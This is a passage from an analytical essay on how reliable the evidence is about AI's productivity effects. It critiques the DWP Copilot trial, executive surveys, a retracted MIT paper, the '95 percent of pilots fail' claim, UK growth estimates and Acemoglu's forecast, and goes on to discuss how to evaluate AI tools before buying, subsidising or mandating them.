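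### Nineteen minutes and the comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. The department chose a random sample of non-users with a similar mix of grades and business areas, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

But the department had handed out the licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often after a nomination by a colleague, so the users had been much more interested in Copilot from the beginning and had more experience with AI. When the analysts controlled for grade, age, job and similar traits, they estimated a saving of 11 minutes. The estimate rose to 19 minutes when they also controlled for interest in AI.

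The department had written its analysis plan before collecting the data and had chosen the version with all the controls as its main estimate, so we can be more confident that nobody picked 19 minutes over 11 because it was larger. But the control for initial interest in Copilot may be a poor one. Users reported that interest after months of using Copilot, and those who had come to like it may have remembered being more interested than they were. The control would then partly measure how well Copilot had worked for them. Since controlling for initial interest changed the estimate by 8 minutes, an unrecorded trait could change it as much, in either direction.

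It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. The department estimated the time saved on each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes, so the figure appears to be a saving per task. The daily total would then be 155 minutes, which is hard to believe because only 30 percent of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

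One possible explanation is that the survey measured time spent on the tasks, as one of the department's two definitions of the outcome suggests. Users might then appear to save time simply because their jobs involved less of this work. The department didn't measure the same people before the trial, which would have helped rule this out.

The department also reported that the quality of work improved by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, but this measured how satisfied staff were with their own work. Users had a reason to give high ratings, because the survey took place about a month before their licences were due to end and 77 percent were extremely interested in keeping them. None of the three evaluations measured whether officials made better decisions.

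The three results also don't independently confirm one another, because both departments took part in the 20,000-person trial and all three evaluations relied heavily on what users believed.

### What executives know about their own firms

Managers asked about AI's effects have to guess what would have happened without it, just as users do. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI. More than 90 percent of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

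This survey does well on several of the checks. The researchers worked with central banks to recruit a broad range of firms, asked the same questions in each country, and got funding from a public research council, a foundation and a university program. At least one researcher disclosed other relevant relationships. Executives also have less reason to please a central bank than software vendors have to please their customers.

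Executives know better than outsiders whether their firm has bought AI, how widely staff use it and whether it has led to job cuts. An executive who has barely introduced AI can reliably report that it has done little. But nobody can look up what sales per employee would have been without AI. Suppose sales per employee normally rise or fall by about 5 percent a year for other reasons. Over three years, these changes add up to about 5 × √3, or 9 percent, in a typical firm. An executive would have little chance of noticing a gain of 1 or 2 percent from AI, so a report of "no effect" may often mean that any effect was too small to notice.

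The nine in ten firms that reported no effect on productivity may also include firms that don't use AI, for which that answer is true by definition. If so, the share that reported some effect rises from 11 percent of all firms surveyed to about 16 percent of those that use AI.

The same executives forecast that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, increase output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Yotzov and colleagues argue that the knowledge needed for such a forecast is spread across the economy, and that executives are well placed to judge their own firms. Averaging thousands of answers cancels many individual mistakes, but not mistakes that executives share, such as optimism they all picked up from the same news.

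The forecasts of job cuts may be more reliable than the productivity forecasts, because executives decide how many people to hire. Even so, US employees surveyed expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

### The materials discovery paper

A study that used company records and random assignment, and did not rely on guesses, would seem to solve these problems. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed to be one. Its sole author, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote that a large American firm gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials. The firm had supposedly assigned 221 teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, that product prototypes rose by 17 percent, and that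 the best scientists gained the most.

On design alone, the paper would rank above nearly every other study of AI at work. It included checks that the groups were similar, standard errors clustered by team, and newer methods for staggered adoption. It also appeared to trace the benefits from better ideas to new products.

The paper became influential before any journal had published it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, among those that cited it. A physicist's forum post, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, adds that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, used it to argue that human-level AI could arrive by 2030. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

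MIT disowned the paper on May 16, 2025. *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT's statement, says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author is no longer there. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their concerns to MIT, added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT has not disclosed what its review found, so the public doesn't know whether any part of the experiment took place.

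MIT investigated the paper in early February, but privacy rules kept the review confidential. The Congressional Research Service cited the paper in a document dated March 27 and the European Central Bank in one dated April 1, and neither had any way of knowing about the review.

Access to the data was the most important missing check. The firm was anonymous, and the paper had no coauthor who could vouch for the records. Companies often have good reasons to keep data private, but a journal or supervisor can still ask to speak to someone at the firm, or have a second researcher inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement. Thanking famous economists in the acknowledgments doesn't replace this check, because economists who comment on a draft usually haven't seen the raw data.

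A public registration from 2022 would have been evidence that the trial existed. The paper's first page gives an ethics approval number for a survey of the scientists but no registration for the trial. According to the forum post, the supposed experiment began years before the author started the doctorate. It is odd for a company to run such a large trial and then hand the results to a new student.

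Experts in materials science could also have helped. Futurism reports that doubts began in January 2025, when a computer scientist asked how the tool worked. A blogger with a background in materials science points out in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* that few companies have so many researchers working on materials as different as metals and polymers. The blogger also doubted that one measure of novelty could work for all of them, and found it suspicious that almost every result was clear and significant. An honest study could have any one of these features, but together they were a reason to ask for the data.

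Some checks required no special knowledge. Toner-Rodgers gave 1,018 as both the total size of the three groups and the size of the sample after removing people who had left the firm or changed teams, so readers couldn't tell how many people the firm had originally assigned, a basic fact about any trial. In an appendix table, some estimates were more than ten times their standard errors, but the stars beside them indicated much weaker significance.

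Now that the paper has been discredited, we know as much about AI and materials discovery as we did before it appeared, and we have no new evidence that such tools fail.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

Weak evidence can make AI look worse as well as better. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) came from MIT NANDA, a project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. It reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, which many people have since repeated as "95 percent of AI pilots fail."

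The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They reported that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into production. By these figures, 75 percent of the organizations that ran a pilot failed to put a tool into production. Most of the 95 percent without a tool in production had never run a pilot. By comparison, nearly 40 percent of organizations reported deploying general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT.

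The definition of success also made tools more likely to be counted as failures. A tool counted as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A firm that gained 1 percent without noticing would count as a failure, and so would one that never measured the result. The researchers had no comparison group, so they couldn't estimate what firms had gained or lost by using the tools.

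The sample was small as well. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organizations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even for a random sample, which this was not, three out of 52 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 16 percent. The researchers also had a stake in the conclusion, since they recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy for the failures they described.

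To estimate a credible failure rate, researchers would list the pilots and set a required return for each before anyone knew the results. They would then follow every pilot on the list, including those that firms quietly abandoned, and compare its results with those of similar work done without the tool.

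## From a study to a policy decision

Even a sound study describes one organization, one set of tasks and one model. Someone deciding whether to buy, subsidize or budget for AI needs to know what it will do somewhere else, usually with a newer model.

### Carrying a result to another setting

Suppose a trial at the lender finds that the tool prevents 50 errors per 1,000 applications from businesses with full accounts, and 10 per 1,000 from businesses without them. At this lender, 80 percent of applicants have full accounts, so the average is 42 per 1,000. A second lender, where only 30 percent have them, should expect 22. This correction, called reweighting, assumes that the tool has the same effect on the same kind of application at both lenders. That assumption would fail if, for example, a committee at the second lender still made every decision.

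Reweighting can't estimate the effect of AI on tasks that nobody tested. Chou and colleagues give the example of programmers who use a coding agent for routine debugging during a two-week experiment and later start using it to migrate code. Suppose 40 percent of the second lender's applicants are farms, which the trial did not cover, and the rest are split equally between businesses with and without full accounts. The tested types of application contribute 18 fewer errors per 1,000 applications overall. If the effect on farm loans could be anything from 50 fewer errors per 1,000 to 50 more, the overall effect is between 38 fewer and 2 more. Collecting more data at the first lender would not narrow that range.

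When a vendor replaces the model, the lender can run what Chou and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, in which both models process the same live applications but officers see only the old model's answers. If the two models make the same recommendation 97 percent of the time, switching should change at most 30 decisions per 1,000. If an earlier study found that the old model reduced errors by 40 per 1,000, the reduction with the new model would be between 10 and 70, provided officers treat its advice as they treated the old model's. If the models disagree on a third of the applications, the lender needs a new trial.

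Wider adoption can also change the effect. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can borrow from another, but if every lender uses the same model, they may all refuse the same person. The mistake then does more harm than a trial at one lender would suggest.

### Buying, subsidizing and budgeting

To decide whether to buy a tool, the lender needs to know how much it costs and how it performs in the lender's own branches compared with current practice. A small trial may be enough if the lender can cancel the contract after a year. Chou and colleagues describe a ladder of evidence that runs from simulations for screening ideas, through pilots and experiments, to long-term comparison groups, and they argue that not every decision requires every step.

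A government considering a subsidy also needs to know whose behavior the subsidy would change. Suppose 40 of 100 lenders would buy the tool anyway, and a subsidy of $200,000 per buyer raises the number to 60. The government pays $12 million for 20 additional adopters, or $600,000 for each one. A study of the first 40 can't show whether this is worth it, because the other 20 wouldn't buy the tool at full price and may gain less from it. Requiring every lender to use the tool would also affect the 40 that don't want it even with a subsidy, so the government would need evidence about them too.

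The UK's AI Skills Boost, which aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, shows how thin the evidence for such a program can be. *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a government explainer, values the training at more than £7.5 billion a year by multiplying 10 million workers by their average output of about £77,000 and an assumed gain of 1 percent. The government calls the result highly uncertain. It also cites research from the International Monetary Fund that links AI skills to wages 7.5 to 8 percent higher within the same occupation. As with Krueger's computer premium, selection could explain much of this difference. The program's progress figure of 1,001,147 is the number of completed courses, not people trained, and some of those people would have trained anyway. Offering places to a random group of employers first would give a much better estimate of the gain.

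To plan a budget, a finance ministry needs to know how much money AI will free up and in which year. Time saved lowers spending only if the organization then pays for fewer hours. If staff use the time to work more carefully, the public may benefit, but the ministry can't also count those hours as a saving. The official forecast is a separate matter. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when an MP asked whether the Treasury assumed productivity gains from AI in its modeling, a minister replied that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's independent forecaster, was responsible for the economic outlook.

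### Where the £400 billion came from

The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, put the potential gain from AI at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked what evidence supported this figure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the government's newer assessment was £55 to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and called these figures "hugely uncertain." Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

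Public First's *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) explains the method:

1. The consultancy took about 17,000 work tasks from an American database of some 800 occupations.
2. It asked a language model how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half.
3. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, and the occupations by their share of US employment and pay.
4. It converted the results to British occupations.
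5. It assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years, based on earlier technologies.

The main evidence is therefore a language model's estimate of what AI could do. The report also cites three early studies, of professional writing, programming and customer support, as signs that generative AI saves time. Nobody measured a gain at a British organization, and firms may not use AI for every task it could speed up. The full effect would take 10 to 20 years, so the 2030 figure also depends on how much of it would occur within seven.

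Google had an interest in a large estimate, because the same report recommends that the government fund research computing and avoid regulation that holds back growth. Public First said that Google supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates. A later Public First report, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, used GPT-4 to classify tasks in a similar way and estimated £550 billion by 2035. Because the methods are so similar, the second report does little to confirm the first.

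The qualifications became less visible as others repeated the number. In *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google wrote that AI could create the £400 billion "under the right conditions." Google later warned that Britain would get only half that amount without wider adoption, according to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*. A government page on AI skills, *Executive summary with introduction and next steps*, named Google's report as the source. But a press release from Skills England, the government's skills agency, credited the action plan, so anyone who read only the press release would have thought the number was the government's own.

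Ministers continued to use two figures. In November 2025 a minister gave the House of Lords the range of £55 to £140 billion, according to Parallel Parliament. The government published its method on January 28, 2026. On the same day, Smith (2026) wrote in *AI Skills Boost*, a post on Skills England's blog, that AI had the potential to add £400 billion.

### The government's own range

The lower range begins with an estimate by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labor productivity over a decade. Government analysts then worked out how much of the ten-year gain would arrive by 2030. They assumed that adoption starts at 5 percent in 2024 and grows by a constant percentage each year, and that the gain in any year is proportional to adoption:

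gain in 2030 = ten-year productivity gain × (adoption in 2030 / adoption in 2034) × size of the economy in 2030

They put the economy in 2030 at £2,840 billion. Applying their formula to all three scenarios gives these results.

| Adoption scenario | Adoption in 2034 | Ten-year productivity gain | Share of gain reached by 2030 | Gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 4.0% | 49% | £55 billion |
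| Medium | 47% | 10.1% | 41% | £117 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 13.5% | 37% | £142 billion |

This improves on the £400 billion figure because anyone can repeat the calculation and change an assumption. If adoption in the medium scenario rose in a straight line instead, it would reach 30 percent by 2030 and the gain would be £184 billion, which is outside the published range. The formula also treats the 5 percent of adoption that already existed in 2024 as new. Subtracting it from both adoption figures lowers the medium estimate to about £97 billion.

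The range of £55 to £140 billion therefore shows how the estimate varies with the speed of adoption and the development of complementary software while the analysts' other assumptions stay fixed. It is not a confidence interval. One of the fixed assumptions is that AI's capabilities do not improve significantly, which could make the whole range too low. A ministry could use the range to compare scenarios, but it would be unwise to plan spending on the assumption that £120 billion will arrive.

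### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a much smaller forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, in the United States over ten years. Rounded, the calculation is

20% of work exposed to AI × 23% of that worth automating × 27% saving in labor cost × 54% labor share of cost = 0.66%

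The first two numbers imply that AI affects about 4.6 percent of work within the decade. The last two imply that it lowers the cost of this work by about 14 percent.

The 27 percent is the average of results from two small studies, a 40 percent saving in an experiment on short professional writing tasks and a 14 percent gain in the rollout of an AI assistant to customer-support agents. The table changes only this one of Acemoglu's inputs.

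| Saving in labor cost | Where the figure comes from | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | Shorter chats in the Alibaba trial | 0.03% |
| 14% | Customer-support rollout | 0.34% |
| 27% | Acemoglu's average | 0.66% |
| 40% | Writing experiment | 0.98% |
| 55% | GitHub's study of programmers, which Public First cites | 1.35% |

Even the largest figure in the table only doubles the forecast. To get a gain of 10 percent with Acemoglu's other inputs, AI would have to save about four times the entire labor cost of the affected tasks, which is impossible. Small and large forecasts must therefore differ mainly in their estimates of how much work AI affects. Acemoglu's weakest input to that estimate is the 23 percent, which he took from a study of computer vision and applied to all exposed work.

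Acemoglu also worried that the studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, where success is clear. He expected smaller savings on harder tasks and lowered the forecast to 0.53 percent. This was a reasonable adjustment in 2024, but the models of 2026 can do much harder work, so the forecast is best read as an estimate based on the models of its time. The calculation also covers only cheaper production of existing goods and services, and leaves out the effects of better or worse decisions.

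The OECD's medium estimate for the UK in 2025 is a ten-year gain of 10.1 percent, about 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. Part of the gap is a difference in definition, because labor productivity also rises when firms respond to AI by investing in more equipment. Allowing for that would raise Acemoglu's figure to roughly 1.2 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from assumptions about adoption. The OECD's medium scenario assumes adoption will reach 47 percent, and using that instead of Acemoglu's 23 percent would double the forecast. The rest must come from AI affecting more kinds of work, for example through complementary software, or from larger savings on each task.

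BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* does a similar calculation for the UK, multiplying task exposure by the gain per worker and the change in adoption. In any such model, a 50 percent error in one term produces a 50 percent error in the answer. Better trials can improve the estimate of the gain per worker, but they can't show how many firms will use AI in 2034.

### Official advice on evaluation

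The UK government also offers detailed advice in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluation. It advises evaluators to look first for a way to run an experiment, and to rule one out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. Experiments are often easier for an AI system than for, say, a new road, because departments control who can log in. The guidance lists three things a department can randomize: who gets access, when they get it, and who receives encouragement or training to use a tool that is open to everyone.

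If an experiment won't work, evaluators should consider quasi-experimental methods, such as difference-in-differences or a comparison around a cut-off. The lender could, for example, allow the tool only for loans above $50,000 and compare decisions just above and just below that amount. This would show the tool's effect on loans of about $50,000, but not on much larger ones.

Theory-based methods are another option, particularly when a department introduces AI along with many other changes. Evaluators list the steps through which the tool should produce a benefit, then collect evidence on whether each step happened. For the lender, the steps might be that officers read the risk estimate, question weak applications and refuse more of the bad ones. If the officers never open the risk estimate, the claim fails at the first step. But according to the guidance, these methods don't aim to measure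 the size of the effect precisely, so they can't supply a number for a budget.

Departments should also record their current practices and results before they introduce the tool. For the lender, this means recording default rates, refusal rates, decision times, the approval rules and any software officers already use. A department that waits until after the rollout will have to rely on what staff remember.

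In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an assessment of its purpose and expected benefit. Unlike the British guidance, which is advice, this rule is mandatory, but an agency can comply without a comparison group.

### A transcription tool for probation officers

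A department can adopt an AI tool widely without a measured benefit. One example is Justice Transcribe, which records and summarizes probation officers' meetings with the people they supervise. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, presented it as a practical example for other public bodies in *Productivity improvement*, an October 2026 case study. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the auditors reported that the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, and that staff spent less time on notes and kept better records.

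The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) shows where such figures come from. Officers used the tool to summarize more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026. The ministry multiplied that number by an assumed saving of 10 minutes per meeting to get 200,000 hours, which it called "an illustrative estimate only." The 450,000 hours are a forecast, and the ministry had warned readers in June not to mistake its forecast for observed use.

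The number of meetings is the sounder part of the calculation, but it can't show how much time is saved per meeting. The total was about 800,000 in early June and, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, 1.5 million in mid-September. That is a rate of about 2.5 million a year, which at 10 minutes each would save about 410,000 hours, close to the forecast. But if the true saving is 3 minutes, because officers have to check and correct the summaries, the total is about 120,000 hours.

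Parallel Parliament's *Probation* (2025) records that the Ministry of Justice piloted AI transcription in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, and that a minister said in October 2025 that the findings would inform decisions on wider use. The ministry reported that the pilot cut note-taking time by 75 percent. It then gave the tool to all probation officers in February and March 2026. If it had chosen at random which offices got the tool first, a few weeks would have been enough to compare the time officers spent on notes in offices with and without it. Now that more than 12,000 officers have the tool, the ministry has no obvious comparison group. It could still randomize extra training or new features, but this would measure the effect of those additions, not of the tool.

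Catching warning signs matters more here than saving time, because officers use these notes to judge whether someone is becoming dangerous. The tool could lead to a bad decision if its summary leaves out a threat, but it may also help officers notice more because they aren't typing. To test this, the ministry could have reviewers check a random sample of notes, written with and without the tool, against recordings of the meetings and count the missed warning signs.

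The same gap exists elsewhere in the justice system. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that courts and other services in England and Wales are introducing AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its full effects. Most evaluations cover technical performance and efficiency rather than fairness or legal outcomes, according to *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge.

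### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting forgoes profit if the tool works, and a trial may end after the vendor has retired the model. Suppose the lender's managers think there is a 60 percent chance that a tool would add $400,000 a year to profit and a 40 percent chance that it would lose $300,000 a year. Adopting it everywhere has an expected gain of $120,000 a year. The lender can instead run a one-year trial in half of its branches for $50,000. The expected gain from those branches is $60,000, or $10,000 after paying for the trial. If the trial reveals which case is true, the lender then adopts the tool only if it helps, for an expected gain of 0.6 × $400,000 = $240,000 a year.

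| How long the result stays relevant, including the trial year | Adopt everywhere now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 years | $240,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 years | $360,000 | $490,000 |

The trial is worthwhile if its result stays relevant for about two years. If the trial might give the wrong answer, the result needs to stay relevant for longer. A new model doesn't necessarily make the result irrelevant. If the tool failed because officers ignored good advice, they may ignore the next model too, but a failure caused by poor risk estimates may disappear with an upgrade. Measuring the quality of the advice separately from the officers' responses helps distinguish these two causes.

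The lender can also shorten the wait by using early signs of default, such as missed payments in the first six months. Chou and colleagues describe the surrogate index, a method that uses past data to relate early measures to a later outcome and then applies this relationship to a new experiment. The method assumes that the tool affects the later outcome only through the early measures, and that the old relationship still holds. These assumptions would fail if the tool led officers to grant more loans with small initial payments, because borrowers would miss fewer early payments but might still default as often in the end.

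An organization can often evaluate a tool without delaying it much, for example by choosing the order of installation at random. After the rollout, the lender could keep a small random group of branches on the old system and compare them with the rest as the vendor updates the model. This comparison would measure the effect of a regularly updated tool, which is closer to what the lender is buying than any single version is.

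How much evidence to demand before acting depends on how easily the decision can be reversed and whom a mistake would harm. A lender can cancel a contract that turns out badly. A law that requires every court to use a risk score is harder to undo, and people wrongly jailed because of it had no say in its adoption. A government should have evidence about the decisions courts make with the tool before making it compulsory, even if waiting for that evidence means missing a generation of models.
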